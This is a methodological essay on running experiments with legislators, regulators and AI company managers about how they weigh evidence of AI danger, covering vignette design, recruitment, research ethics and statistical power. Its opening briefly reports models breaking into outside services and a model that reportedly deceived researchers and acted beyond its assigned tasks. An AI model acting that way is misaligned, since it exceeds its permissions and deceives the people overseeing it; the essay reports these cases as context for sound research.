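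A vignette for company leaders could say that they run the company and include "your own testing team" among the possible sources of evidence. Events in 2026 suggest realistic choices to offer them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When it announced this in August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI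 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Companies have also taken smaller steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models to selected partners first and slowed some releases. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

A leader can therefore cancel one model and go on training the next, or release a model while pausing work on its successor. A single question running from "release" to "pause" would miss this. It is better to ask two:

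- What would you do with this model: release it on schedule, release it on schedule with extra safeguards, offer it to selected partners first, postpone it until your staff have fixed the problem, or cancel it?
- What would you do about training the next model: continue, pause the largest runs, or pause all of them?

### Estimating the effect of each feature

The table shows made-up answers from four officials. Each official judged two pairs of reports and picked the report in each pair that more urgently called for a hearing. Only the source and the confirmation vary, to keep the arithmetic short.

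| Official | Report A | Report B | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, unconfirmed | Government, confirmed | B |
| 1 | Company, confirmed | Government, unconfirmed | A |
| 2 | Government, unconfirmed | Company, unconfirmed | A |
| 2 | Government, confirmed | Company, confirmed | A |
| 3 | Company, unconfirmed | Company, confirmed | B |
| 3 | Government, confirmed | Government, unconfirmed | B |
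| 4 | Company, confirmed | Government, unconfirmed | B |
| 4 | Company, unconfirmed | Government, confirmed | B |

The officials saw 16 reports. Eight came from the government institute, and they picked six of those. They picked only two of the eight company reports. The estimated effect of a government source, compared with a company source, is

$$\frac{6}{8}-\frac{2}{8}=0.50$$

or 50 percentage points. They picked five of the eight confirmed reports and three of the eight unconfirmed ones, so the effect of confirmation is 25 points. Hainmueller and colleagues call this quantity the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that people pick a report when one feature switches from one level to another, averaged over all the other features of that report and of the report beside it. When the researcher has excluded some combinations, the features are no longer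 independent, so the researcher has to subtract separately within each group of comparable reports and then average the results.

An average can hide large differences between sources. Officials picked two of the four confirmed company reports and none of the four unconfirmed ones, a gap of 50 points. They picked three of the four confirmed government reports and three of the four unconfirmed ones. In these answers, the average gain of 25 points from confirmation came entirely from the company reports.

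The average also depends on how often each level appears. Half the reports in the table came from companies. If three-quarters of the reports that reach officials in real life come from companies, weighting the two gaps to match gives an effect of 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 0, or 37.5 points. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason to use others, partly because a researcher could choose weights that exaggerate a result.

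Eight picks by four people are far too few to support any conclusion. Picking one report means rejecting the other, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore treat each person's answers as a cluster when they calculate the margin of error. For small samples, they suggest having a computer draw participants at random many times, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculate the effect each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

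Pooling several pairs from each person is also valid only if earlier pairs don't affect later answers. They might, because a 5% risk could look small to someone who has just read about a 20% risk. The researcher can check by comparing answers to the first pair with answers to the rest. If the answers differ, only the first pair is safe to use, and the study loses most of its data.

A forced choice shows which report an official finds more urgent, but not whether they think either deserves attention, because an official who would ignore both still has to pick one. Lundgren and Tallberg asked for both a choice and a rating of each proposal from 1 to 7. In the choices, proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on the other two features. Yet even the less popular kinds of proposal had average ratings above the midpoint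 of the scale. From the choices alone, a reader might have concluded that people opposed regulation aimed at innovation, when they supported it only slightly less.

For the hospital reports, officials could pick the more urgent report in each pair and then make the decision for their group on each report separately. The same subtraction gives the effect on those decisions. If 40% of reports with a government source lead to a hearing and 30% of those with a company source do, the effect of a government source rather than a company source is 10 percentage points. Company leaders could judge one report at a time instead of in pairs, since they don't have to choose which of two other companies' models to postpone.

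### What officials read into a company's name

The calculation shows the effect of replacing "the company that made the model" with "a government testing institute", but not the reason for it. An official who reads a company's warning about its own model may think the company wouldn't admit the danger unless it were real. The official may also suspect the company of boasting, since a model that can break into hospitals must be very capable, or assume that the company knows its model better than any outsider could.

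These reactions can cancel out. Suppose the company's name makes officials 10 percentage points less likely to call a hearing because they suspect its motives, and 8 points more likely because they think its model must be unusually capable. The measured effect would be a drop of 2 points, and the researcher might conclude that officials don't care where evidence comes from, even though both reactions were large.

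This is a failure of information equivalence, which Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define formally. Let $B_i(Z)$ be what participant $i$ believes about the background of a scenario after reading version $Z$ of the text. Information equivalence requires

$$B_i(Z=1)=B_i(Z=0)$$

for every participant. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because participants form the background beliefs only after they have read their version.

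Dafoe and colleagues showed that varying one feature of a vignette can easily change what participants believe about others. In 2015 they gave 3,080 Americans a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. Participants who were told it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more likely to have a white and Christian majority, and more likely to be allied with the United States. In the basic version of the scenario, the two groups differed on every background belief the researchers measured. These inferences were reasonable, because democracies do differ from other countries in these ways. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that researchers can predict which beliefs will shift by asking what usually goes along with the varied feature in the real world.

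The same test reveals problems elsewhere in the hospital report. A $2 billion delay suggests a more valuable and probably more capable model than a $200 million delay does. If rivals have postponed their models, officials may assume that the rivals found the same danger.

Some experiments on AI show this problem even more plainly. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment in which Americans read one of several short articles about an AI arms race. One article quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and another quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all people. Musk's article lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, and the other articles had little effect. But the articles differed in both speaker and message, so readers may have found Musk more persuasive than Hawking, or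 a plain warning more persuasive than an appeal to common humanity.

Whether a vignette needs information equivalence depends on the research question. A government institute that wants to know whether its name on a report will get more attention than a company's can just compare the two, because whatever officials infer from the names is part of the effect it wants to measure. But a researcher testing whether officials discount evidence because they distrust companies' motives has to keep officials' other beliefs the same across versions of the vignette.

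### Keeping the other beliefs the same

Dafoe and colleagues tried to reduce the unwanted differences in belief by asking participants to treat the scenario as general, not as a story about any particular case, but the differences stayed about as large.

Stating background facts works better. Every version of the hospital report, whoever its source, could include the sentence "On general tests, the model does about as well as the strongest models already on sale". In the nuclear experiment, adding facts about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those subjects and closely related ones, but almost never removed them. Differences on other subjects, such as religion, remained. An added fact can also widen the gap in beliefs about the source's motives. If the report adds that the company had planned to release the model next week, a warning from the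 company looks much more like a confession against its own interest, while a warning from a university looks no different.

The most effective remedy was to build an accident into the story. In one version of the nuclear scenario, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In half the texts the president died and the army took over, and in the other half the president survived and the country stayed democratic. Because chance had decided the form of government, participants had less reason to infer anything else about the country from it. The differences in belief shrank on most subjects, even those that the stated facts had covered.

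In the hospital report, an accident could explain whether the rivals release their models. Half the texts could say that a fire at a data centre forced both rivals to postpone their models, and half that firefighters put the fire out in time for the rivals to release them this month. Officials would then have no reason to think that the rivals had found a danger. For the source of the evidence, the text could say that a coin toss sends every new model to one of two laboratories, one run by the AI industry and one by the government, and that both run the same test and must publish what they find. This removes the suspicion that a government would only test a model it was already worried about.

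The coin toss needs careful wording. Dafoe and colleagues describe an experiment in which employees won or lost a place in their firm's childcare centre by lottery, and the two groups still ended up with somewhat different beliefs about the firm. The researchers hadn't stated the odds, so losers may have thought that the firm offered only a few places. Using a coin toss between two laboratories also narrows the result, because the experiment then measures how officials respond to sources in a system that doesn't exist. They might respond differently to an ordinary company report.

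Placebo questions test whether a remedy has worked. They ask about things that the varied feature can't have caused, so the groups should give the same answers. Dafoe and colleagues asked what the imagined country had been like ten years earlier. For the hospital report, the researcher could ask how capable the company's previous model was, or how many security staff the company had a year ago. If officials who read the company's own report think the previous model was more capable, the company's name has affected more than their view of the source. Similar answers are only mildly reassuring, because with a small group of officials, even a fairly large difference can be hard to tell from chance.

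The researcher can also measure the competing beliefs by asking officials how capable they think the new model is and how honest they think the source is. But measuring a belief doesn't hold it constant, and someone who has just refused to call a hearing may justify that decision by playing down the model's ability. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving information about the competing belief to a random subset of participants. Suppose a company source lowers support for a hearing by 12 points when the report doesn't mention how capable the model is, and by 5 points when it does. The difference, 7 points, is the part of the effect that disappears once officials know the model's ability. Comparing two effects requires far more participants than estimating one, which is a serious drawback in studies of officials.

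### How much detail to include

Each added fact makes the report in the vignette longer, which can weaken the effect being measured. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three well-known experiments, each with more than 4,000 people from online survey panels, and varied how detailed or abstract the scenarios were. Adding context made the effects smaller but did not reverse them. Participants who read the longer versions were also less able to remember the fact whose effect was being tested, which probably explains why it influenced them less.

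The kind of detail also mattered in an experiment on a trade deal. Filler (background with no bearing on the decision) did not significantly change the size of the effect, but details that could affect how people felt about the deal reduced it. The facts that protect information equivalence are of this second kind, so including them may also reduce the effect. For example, a statement about the model's general ability belongs in the hospital report only because it might change an official's decision.

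The two findings support different designs, and the choice should depend on the study's purpose. Brutger and colleagues suggest a sparse text for showing that an effect exists, and a richer one for learning how much it matters alongside an official's other considerations. A team that has 80 legislators and wants to test whether confirmation makes any difference should cut the report to the source, the probability and the confirmation. A team studying how officials weigh confirmation against cost and rivals should keep the full text and accept smaller effects. In either case, one or two background facts are better than ten, and they should be facts that officials were guessing about in a pilot.

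The researcher also has to decide whether to name the company. In the nuclear weapons experiment that Brutger and colleagues repeated, it made little difference whether the target was Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or "a foreign country". But a politician's endorsement of an immigration policy had a stronger effect if it came from Donald Trump or Joe Biden than if it came from an invented politician. Naming OpenAI would probably have a similar effect to naming a famous politician, since many officials had opinions about the company even before its models broke into Hugging Face. "A large American AI company" is the better choice for studying how officials weigh evidence, but a study of how they would respond to OpenAI's next report should name OpenAI.

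### Real results and misread scores

Officials might not take a made-up report seriously, a worry economists often have about hypothetical questions. Brutger and colleagues found no sign that calling a scenario hypothetical changed the results of any of their three experiments. Their participants weren't officials, who may be less patient with invented cases. Still, given this finding, researchers have little excuse for presenting invented evidence as real, and a legislator who believed the hospital report could repeat it in a hearing.

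Real results have a different use. They show what officials make of evidence in the form in which it reaches them, jargon included. Much of it comes as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, and a score is easy to misread. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs are right only 65% of the time. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score:

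- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score mostly supports this.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. This needs more evidence, such as open-ended questions and other subjects.
- The model has general reasoning ability at graduate level. The score largely fails to support this, because GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science.

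A single score may not be enough to prove that a model has the broader abilities, though other tests may show that it does. Salaudeen and colleagues advise policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. They warn that misread scores could lead to false confidence in unsafe systems or needless limits on safe ones. This matters for regulators in Europe because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI models.

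A simple experiment could test this advice. Officials would read that a model scored 95% on GPQA and say how far they agree with each of the three claims. A random half would read the guide's three questions first. If those officials agree less than the other half with the claim about general reasoning, but just as much with the claim about multiple-choice questions, the guide has taught them to tell strong claims from weak ones. If they agree less with all three claims, it has only made them more suspicious of scores.

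People can also underrate an improvement in a model's score. A rise from 85% to 95% cuts the model's errors by two-thirds, from 15 in every hundred questions to 5, but it sounds modest. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read about the same improvement as either a rise in correct answers or a fall in mistakes, then compare how much progress each group thinks it represents.

For the hospital report, it is safer to describe what the model did than to give a score. Readers have to guess less from "broke into a copy of a hospital group's network" than from "scored 92% on a hacking benchmark". The description still leaves a gap between the test and the claim, because a copy of a network has no security staff watching it. A careful official should notice this, so the researcher could add a level to the table in which staff were on guard during the test.

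### The order of the questions

Before reading anything, officials should estimate the chance that criminals will use a newly released AI model to attack a hospital group within a year. After the first report, they should estimate it again for the model described there. These two estimates are the prior and posterior needed to measure how much they updated. Asking again after every report would tire them. The second estimate and the decision on whether to call a hearing should come in random order, because officials who have just written "20%" may feel obliged to call one. Dafoe and colleagues also randomised the order of their questions, and found no order effects that mattered.

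The researcher should ask about general attitudes to regulation and technology companies at the beginning, since reading an alarming report could change them. Questions about the company's honesty, the model's ability and the placebo subjects come after officials make their decision, so that the questions can't influence it.

The manipulation checks come last. Some are factual, such as "Who produced the evidence?" and "Had anyone else checked it?" But an official can remember that a second team agreed and still doubt the result, so another question should measure belief, such as "If another team repeated this work, how likely is it that they would reach a similar estimate?" If confirmation doesn't raise these likelihood ratings, it is hard to tell from a lack of effect on hearings whether officials value confirmed evidence.

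Researchers should analyse everyone, including people who fail a factual check about the vignette, and report the failure rates. If 90% of the officials who read about a $2 billion cost remember it, but only 60% of those who read about $200 million do, dropping the rest would compare nearly everyone in one group with the most attentive members of the other. The groups would then no longer differ only by chance. Dropping people who fail an attention check before random assignment doesn't cause this problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments that compared an expert's vignette about a policy risk with an interactive version. The experiments screened participants for attention and comprehension, then asked vignette readers further comprehension questions after the story.

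Those experiments also had a placebo group, which used the same interactive writing tool as the main group but for an unrelated event, so the novelty of the tool couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If a study of the hospital report includes a group with no AI evidence, that group should get a report of the same length and format on another subject, such as an ageing bridge. Officials who read nothing would differ from the others both in what they know and in how long they have just spent thinking about a danger.

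## Recruiting legislators, regulators and lab leaders

The invented hospital report is useful only if officials agree to read it, and they are few, busy and often wary of researchers. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, advise first deciding whether a study needs officials at all. They think it does when it is about how decision-makers themselves choose, particularly on subjects where they would avoid answering a direct question. Officials add little if the theory being tested applies to everybody, or if public records already show the behaviour.

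Researchers should use legislative records to find out which bills legislators cosponsored after an AI incident. But they will have to ask regulators whether an imprecise estimate of danger would lead them to demand a company's test records or order a delay, because there are too few real cases to compare.

### Ways of reaching officials

Response rates are highest when officials take the survey as part of something they already attend, like the military college courses where Friedman ran his calibration surveys for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. A course on AI risk could give officials the same personal feedback those surveys did by mixing questions about published test results into the experiment.

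Turnout is high, but the researcher has less control, because the participants are whoever the college enrols and the colleges checked every survey in advance for relevance to their students. Friedman considers low effort the main drawback, since people put less work into a survey than into a real decision. Students may also find it hard to refuse a survey that is on their timetable, so teachers shouldn't know who took part.

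Vivalt and Coville recruited at workshops where government staff were already meeting researchers. In pilots, participants filled in the survey alone on tablets, but the unfamiliar tablets made the answers noisier, so Vivalt and Coville switched to one-to-one interviews. Interviewers could work only during breaks and lunches, and averaged 23 participants per workshop. The paper's text gives a response rate of 31% (162 of 526 eligible attendees), but one of its tables gives 37%, apparently because the table counts more attendees as eligible and adds 22 people who answered after their workshop. When they emailed 479 past attendees to arrange video calls, only 10% took part.

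The venue also affected who took part. Policymakers made up 38% of the people interviewed at workshops, but only 4% of those who stopped at a survey table at the two banks' headquarters in Washington, where most passers-by worked for the banks. A researcher who set up a table at an AI policy conference might quickly fill a sample with lobbyists and think tank staff.

Cold emails reach more people, but few respond. For *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys*, Heinzel, Weaver and Briggs (2024) generated 4,949 addresses for World Bank project leaders from names on the bank's website. About 53% of the messages never arrived, often because the person had left. Spam filters caught the first two rounds. After the researchers deleted most of the links, more than 50 people wrote back to apologise for missing the earlier message. Of the 2,328 people who received the email,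 178 completed the survey.

Heinzel and colleagues also tested incentives by randomly varying what the email promised. Offering a lottery for a $100 gift card cut the response rate from roughly 8% to 5%. The researchers didn't test why, but they suggest that staff may have been unsure of the gift rules or thought less of researchers who offered money. Neither a $10 donation to charity for each completed survey nor a promise to send the results made a detectable difference.

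That last finding is surprising, because Dietrich and colleagues recommend offering results. In one of their surveys, more than 90% of respondents wanted to hear what the study had found. But those people had already agreed to take part, so their interest doesn't show what would persuade others to do so. The offer may still be worthwhile, because people who received it spent longer on the World Bank survey, although Heinzel and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

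Persistence seems to help more. Dietrich and colleagues report response rates of 53% and 85% in two of their studies. One of the three researchers sends up to three emails, three days apart, and starts phoning four days after the first. *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?* (Morgan, Roman and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of all 120 New Jersey state legislators. Two rounds of emails got answers from 24%, and phone calls to the offices of the rest brought the total to 55%. The survey took five minutes, asked only for facts such as race and gender, and implemented a law that 109 of the legislators had voted for. A survey on AI regulation would have none of these advantages.

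Postal surveys can also get higher response rates than online ones. When Fisher and Herrick compared the two with US state legislators in 2012, about 30% of those surveyed by post responded, compared with about 10% of those surveyed online. Both groups of respondents were reasonably representative of state legislators as a whole.

With a standing panel, researchers don't have to recruit new people for every study. The University of Gothenburg regularly surveys a volunteer panel of Swedish politicians. Naurin and Öhberg (2019), in *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, received answers from 1,864 of them, a response rate of 63%. Because these politicians had already volunteered, that rate can't be compared directly with the response rate to cold emails. The great advantage for AI research is speed. If a panel had given its estimates of AI risk in June 2026, researchers could have asked the same people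 again in August, after the break-ins, and compared the answers. But repeated surveys about AI may also make panel members pay more attention to it than their colleagues do.

| Approach | Share who took part | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey within a military college course | Over 90% in most classes | Choice of participants and some control over questions |
| Interviews at development workshops | 31% | Speed, at about 23 people per event |
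| Emails to past workshop attendees | 10% | Most of the potential sample |
| Cold emails to World Bank project leaders | 7.6% of those reached | Most of the potential sample |
| Emails and calls to New Jersey legislators | 55% | Certainty about who answered |
| Standing panel of Swedish politicians | 63% of members | Politicians who would never join a panel |

These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the method explains only part of the differences between them. A high response rate also doesn't guarantee a good sample. If 90% of a class of colonels answer, the results describe colonels very well but don't describe legislators.

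### Legislators and their staff

The calls in New Jersey confirmed that legislators seldom read their official email and that aides decide what reaches them. Morgan and colleagues therefore asked to resend the survey to whichever aide answered the phone. This worked well for a survey of facts that an aide can check, such as a member's race or term of office, but an aide can't report how likely the member thinks it is that criminals will use AI to attack a hospital.

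Aides' own opinions still matter, because they read the incident reports and draft the bills. Researchers should invite them openly as participants, ask at the end whether the respondent is the member or an aide, and analyse the two groups separately. Researchers should also assign the treatment to whole offices. Otherwise an aide might read that a government institute found the danger while the member reads that the company did, and the two might discuss what they read.

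Gender could also skew the sample. In New Jersey, 71% of the women in the legislature answered, compared with 47% of the men. If women and men respond differently to evidence of danger, the average effect in such a sample will differ from that in the whole legislature, and the researcher should weight the results by gender to correct for this.

Meeting members in person lets a researcher know who is answering, but it takes time. Hardt met 120 civilian and military representatives at NATO over six months. Each completed a five-minute experiment on paper and then talked with her for the rest of the appointment. Dietrich and colleagues recommend combining an experiment with a conversation because officials like to explain their views aloud. In five minutes, though, a legislator can read one hospital report and answer a few questions, but can't compare five pairs. A researcher may have to choose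 between recruiting more members and asking each one more questions.

Slow recruitment is a bigger problem for studies of AI than for studies of trade or war. Hafner-Burton and her team needed almost two years to recruit the leaders for their trade study. An AI system that seemed alarming at the start of such a study could be obsolete by the end, and participants recruited late would know about incidents that earlier participants didn't. Recruiting in short waves and randomly assigning treatments within each wave would at least ensure that each comparison is between people who have seen the same news.

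### Regulators

Regulators are easier to identify than legislators' aides but less free to answer. Hafner-Burton notes that many can't accept payment, and the World Bank limits gifts to its staff to $100 a year, which restricted what Heinzel and colleagues could offer them. Regulators may also need permission from their agency's lawyers or press office. They have reason to be careful, because a regulator who says she would delay an invented AI model might later be accused of prejudging a real one.

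It may be best to approach the agency before its employees. Its training department could include the experiment in a course on AI evaluation, much as Friedman's colleges did, and offer staff feedback on how well they interpret test results. But approval could take months, and the agency might object to questions about its own powers. Dietrich and colleagues similarly note that partner institutions help with access but usually have their own ideas about the content. The researcher should decide beforehand which questions are essential, and drop the partnership if the agency removes them.

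Approval from above can also affect the answers. Dietrich and colleagues warn that people who might be identified may answer as they think their agency would want. The vignette could therefore use an invented agency, and nobody at the real one should see individual answers. Swedlund had to promise aid officials that she wouldn't name their institutions. An AI study might have to do the same, even though it would be interesting to compare, say, a safety regulator with a competition authority.

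Former regulators can usually speak more freely than current ones. They know how an agency weighs evidence against the risk of losing in court, though their knowledge of AI may be out of date. A researcher could recruit both groups, provided they randomize the treatment within each.

### Leaders of AI companies

Perhaps a few dozen lab leaders can decide to cancel a leading AI model or pause the training of the next one. Even if all of them took part, an experiment that split them into two groups could detect only a very large effect. They also have stronger reasons than officials to refuse to take part. A written answer that a 5% chance of a fatal attack wouldn't stop a release could embarrass the company or turn up in a lawsuit, while customers and investors could take the opposite answer as a promise.

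Removing names wouldn't protect the identities of participants from AI companies. Suppose 40 people from six companies take part, and the published data list each person's company, field (safety, policy or product), seniority (three levels) and sex. That makes 108 possible combinations. If participants were spread across these at random, about 70% would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague could probably work out who they were. The researcher should publish only averages for groups large enough to hide individuals, which rules out comparing companies. The researcher should also avoid open questions that might reveal confidential details, and delete the list linking names to answers.

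A list experiment hides individual answers. Participants see a list of statements and say how many are true of their company, but not which ones. A random half see an extra, sensitive statement, such as "we have released a model despite unresolved objections from safety staff". If the average count is 1.8 without it and 2.1 with it, about 30% of participants think the sensitive statement is true. Swedlund used this method to estimate that more than 45% of aid officials thought their agency would not suspend aid after severe repression if the recipient government complied in other ways.

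A list experiment gives less precise estimates. If the number of items people report typically varies by about one, comparing two groups of 40 managers would give a margin of error of plus or minus 44 percentage points. The method could work with several hundred employees, but not with lab leaders.

The realistic substitutes for lab leaders are the managers whose work reaches them. Dietrich and colleagues similarly recommend presidential advisers or senior military officers as proxies for inaccessible presidents. In an AI company, these could be safety managers, who interpret test results; policy managers, who deal with governments; and product managers, who are directly affected by delays. Each group should answer questions about decisions its members make. A safety manager could say whether a result is serious enough to take to the chief executive, and a product manager could say whether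 to offer the model to selected customers first.

These managers won't respond exactly as a chief executive would. People who join a safety team probably worry more about AI than average, and product managers have launch dates to meet. If a confirmed test result changes the views of both groups, that is better evidence that it would change a leader's views than if it affects only the safety team. Retired executives would also be useful because they have made such decisions and may have less to lose by answering, although some will still own shares.

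Access will probably depend on trust and on convincing people that taking part will benefit them. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund recall in Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, that one official asked them, "if I participate, what can you do for me?" Companies would value findings on how regulators read a safety report, but they could use them to write reports that reassure without informing. Researchers should therefore release the findings to everyone, including companies, at the same time.

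### Consent, deception and officials' time

A survey experiment can ask for consent in the usual way. Participants learn who is running the study, how long it will take, what will happen to their answers and that the hospital report is invented, but they aren't told which detail in it varies.

Politicians don't seem to mind survey experiments much. Naurin and Öhberg asked Swedish politicians and citizens how ethically problematic they found six survey practices. Both groups objected less to random variation in what participants read than to researchers failing to analyse the data or report the results to participants. Politicians were slightly more concerned than citizens overall, which counts against the common belief that people in public life can put up with more. Swedish politicians tend to trust scholars, so politicians elsewhere may object more strongly.

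Field experiments are harder to justify because many work only if officials don't know that they are taking part. In a common version, researchers email legislators as invented constituents and compare the replies. Zittel, Louwerse and colleagues (2023), in *Should we conduct correspondence study field experiments with political elites?*, conclude that such studies are worth pursuing because they can improve government, but that the trade-offs are particularly difficult. An earlier conference version, Zittel, Pedersen and Louwerse's *Should We Do Field Experiments with Parliamentary Elites?*, lists three risks: the emails interrupt representatives' important work, politicians may start to doubt that emails from real constituents are genuine, and they may stop trusting researchers. Desposato (2018), in *Subjects' and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, found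 that in some cases half of the citizens surveyed would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent.

Something close to the third risk happened in Britain. In late 2020, Campbell and Bolet sent all 650 MPs two short emails from invented constituents about the economic effects of the pandemic, varying each constituent's apparent party, job, gender and ethnicity. The ethics committee at King's College London first wanted the researchers to warn MPs in advance, but then accepted a debriefing afterwards. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) reports that the debriefing provoked public complaints that the researchers had deceived MPs and wasted their staff's time during an emergency. The Speaker of the House of Commons was among those who objected, according to the *Introduction to Symposium* that opened an academic debate on the case. 161 MPs (25%)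 withdrew their data, and researchers can't rule out that these were also the MPs who treated constituents differently.

Ethics committees disagree about such studies. *Ethics audits in cross-national research*, by Pedersen, Louwerse and Zittel, discusses four national reviews of one project. The German and Dutch researchers didn't have to tell politicians about the study before or after it. A Danish version collapsed because the university would have required each politician to opt in after the debriefing.

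Campbell and Bolet regret the study's timing and how they explained it, but they still think researchers shouldn't need elected officials' consent for this kind of research. Their best argument is that few legislators would admit to ignoring some constituents because of their ethnicity, and some may not know they do it. That argument hardly applies to evidence about AI. A real organisation can send real briefings to randomly chosen offices, as the think tank working with Schiff and Schiff did. This avoids deceiving the offices with invented constituents, though they still haven't agreed to be studied.

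Studies take up officials' time even when they deceive nobody. If each of the 1,300 emails to MPs took a caseworker five minutes, the study used about 108 hours that could have gone to real constituents. Dietrich and colleagues mention complaints about local legislators being tired of surveys that take time from their offices. The United States has only a few thousand state legislators, so every careless AI survey will make the next one harder to run. Research teams could share one annual survey and each buy a few minutes of it, which would also stop several teams from sending different invented disaster scenarios to the same offices.

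Debriefing matters more than usual when the invented evidence is alarming. A legislator who reads a fictional report that an AI model shut down a hospital and about 50 patients died may later remember the deaths but forget that they were invented. Researchers should debrief participants on the screen straight after the last question, before the thank-you message. They should state plainly that the company, the test and the 20% figure were made up, and summarise what real tests have found, including the uncertain results. People who abandon the survey halfway need the same message by email, since they may have read the report but not the correction. Two weeks later, researchers could briefly follow up to ask whether participants remember the report as real.

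Campbell and Bolet's other lessons apply here. The lead researcher should sign every message, because junior colleagues in Britain received some of the abuse. The team should also prepare a plain explanation for journalists and reconsider the timing just before sending messages. A message about an invented hospital attack could cause confusion or distress if it arrived in the week of a real one.

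### Funders who want to persuade

The organisations most willing to fund an elite experiment on AI risk will often want a particular result. An advocacy group may hope that legislators will support compulsory testing, and a company may hope that they will find its safety report reassuring. Either could influence the study without falsifying anything, by choosing the most dramatic treatment, leaving out questions that might get awkward answers or keeping a disappointing result private. Small details can also make a study appear to favour one side. Heinzel and colleagues chose a well-known charity for their donations, but a donation to an AI safety group would probably attract some legislators and put off others.

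The researchers and the funder also want different things from the data. Suppose a trial compares two briefings. The first raises support for a bill by 12 points but leaves officials believing that an AI model broke into 60% of test networks, when the real figure was 20%. The second raises support by 6 points and leaves them believing the figure was 22%. A funder who only wants the bill passed will use the first briefing, and will have learned from the trial how to mislead legislators more effectively.

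Companies and campaign groups already brief legislators on AI, and almost nobody checks what the legislators believe afterwards. Advocates of trials can argue that measuring this would make outreach more accountable. That is a good reason to allow such trials, but only if the funder can't hide the results and the researchers measure the accuracy of legislators' beliefs as well as their support for a bill. A private trial that measures only support doesn't help the public, and the side with more money can run more of them.

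The reply would be more convincing if the researchers met a few conditions. They should publicly register their hypotheses, treatments and outcomes before collecting data, which Dietrich and colleagues suggest makes it harder to bias a study towards a desired result. Their contract should let them publish whatever they find, along with the full text of every briefing. They should tell all participants who is paying, even though some people who distrust the funder will then decline, and report how many did. They should also include real evidence that the funder would rather not show, such as the trial in which beginners with AI completed no more of the core laboratory tasks than beginners without it. A funder who refuses to pay for that part of the study probably wants a campaign, and researchers should decline the work.

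## Small samples, and ordinary people as substitutes for officials

Even researchers who recruit well and stay independent of their funder may end up with only 100 officials. They can calculate before recruiting whether that is enough to detect the effect they hope to find.

### How many officials an experiment needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a random half of a group of officials read a hospital report from a government institute, the other half read the same report from a company, and everyone says whether they would call a hearing. If roughly half of them say yes, the number needed in each group to detect a difference of $d$ is

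$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{d^2}\approx\frac{3.9}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The $0.5\times0.5$ is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely. To detect a 10-point effect, the researcher needs about 390 officials per group, or nearly 800 in all, which is more than the full membership of six 120-member state houses. The researcher needs fewer people when the answers are lopsided, and telling 20% apart from 10% takes about 200 per group.

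With 100 officials in two groups of 50, the same formula gives a detectable effect of about 28 points, such as the government institute's name raising support for a hearing from 36% to 64%. Few details in a vignette have effects that large. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments in which the median effect was 5 points. Detecting a 5-point effect with one answer per person would take more than 3,000 officials.

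Recruiting an entire chamber doesn't remove this error. It comes from randomly assigning members to read different reports, and a different assignment would have given a different result.

A study that is too small can also exaggerate the effect it finds. Suppose the true effect is 10 points and 100 officials take part. The study has about a 17% chance of a significant result. A difference must reach about 20 points to be significant in a study of this size, so any significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice the true effect. If journals mostly print significant results, readers will think officials are much easier to sway than they are.

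### Asking each official several times

The cheapest remedy is to get more answers from each official. Each could judge six hospital reports in random order, three from the government institute and three from the company. If $N$ officials each judge $m$ reports of each kind, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference (its typical error due to chance) is

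$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.25\times(1-\rho)}{m\,N}}$$

With 100 officials, three reports of each kind and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 3.4 points. An effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error for the study to have 80% power, so the smallest detectable effect is about 10 points.

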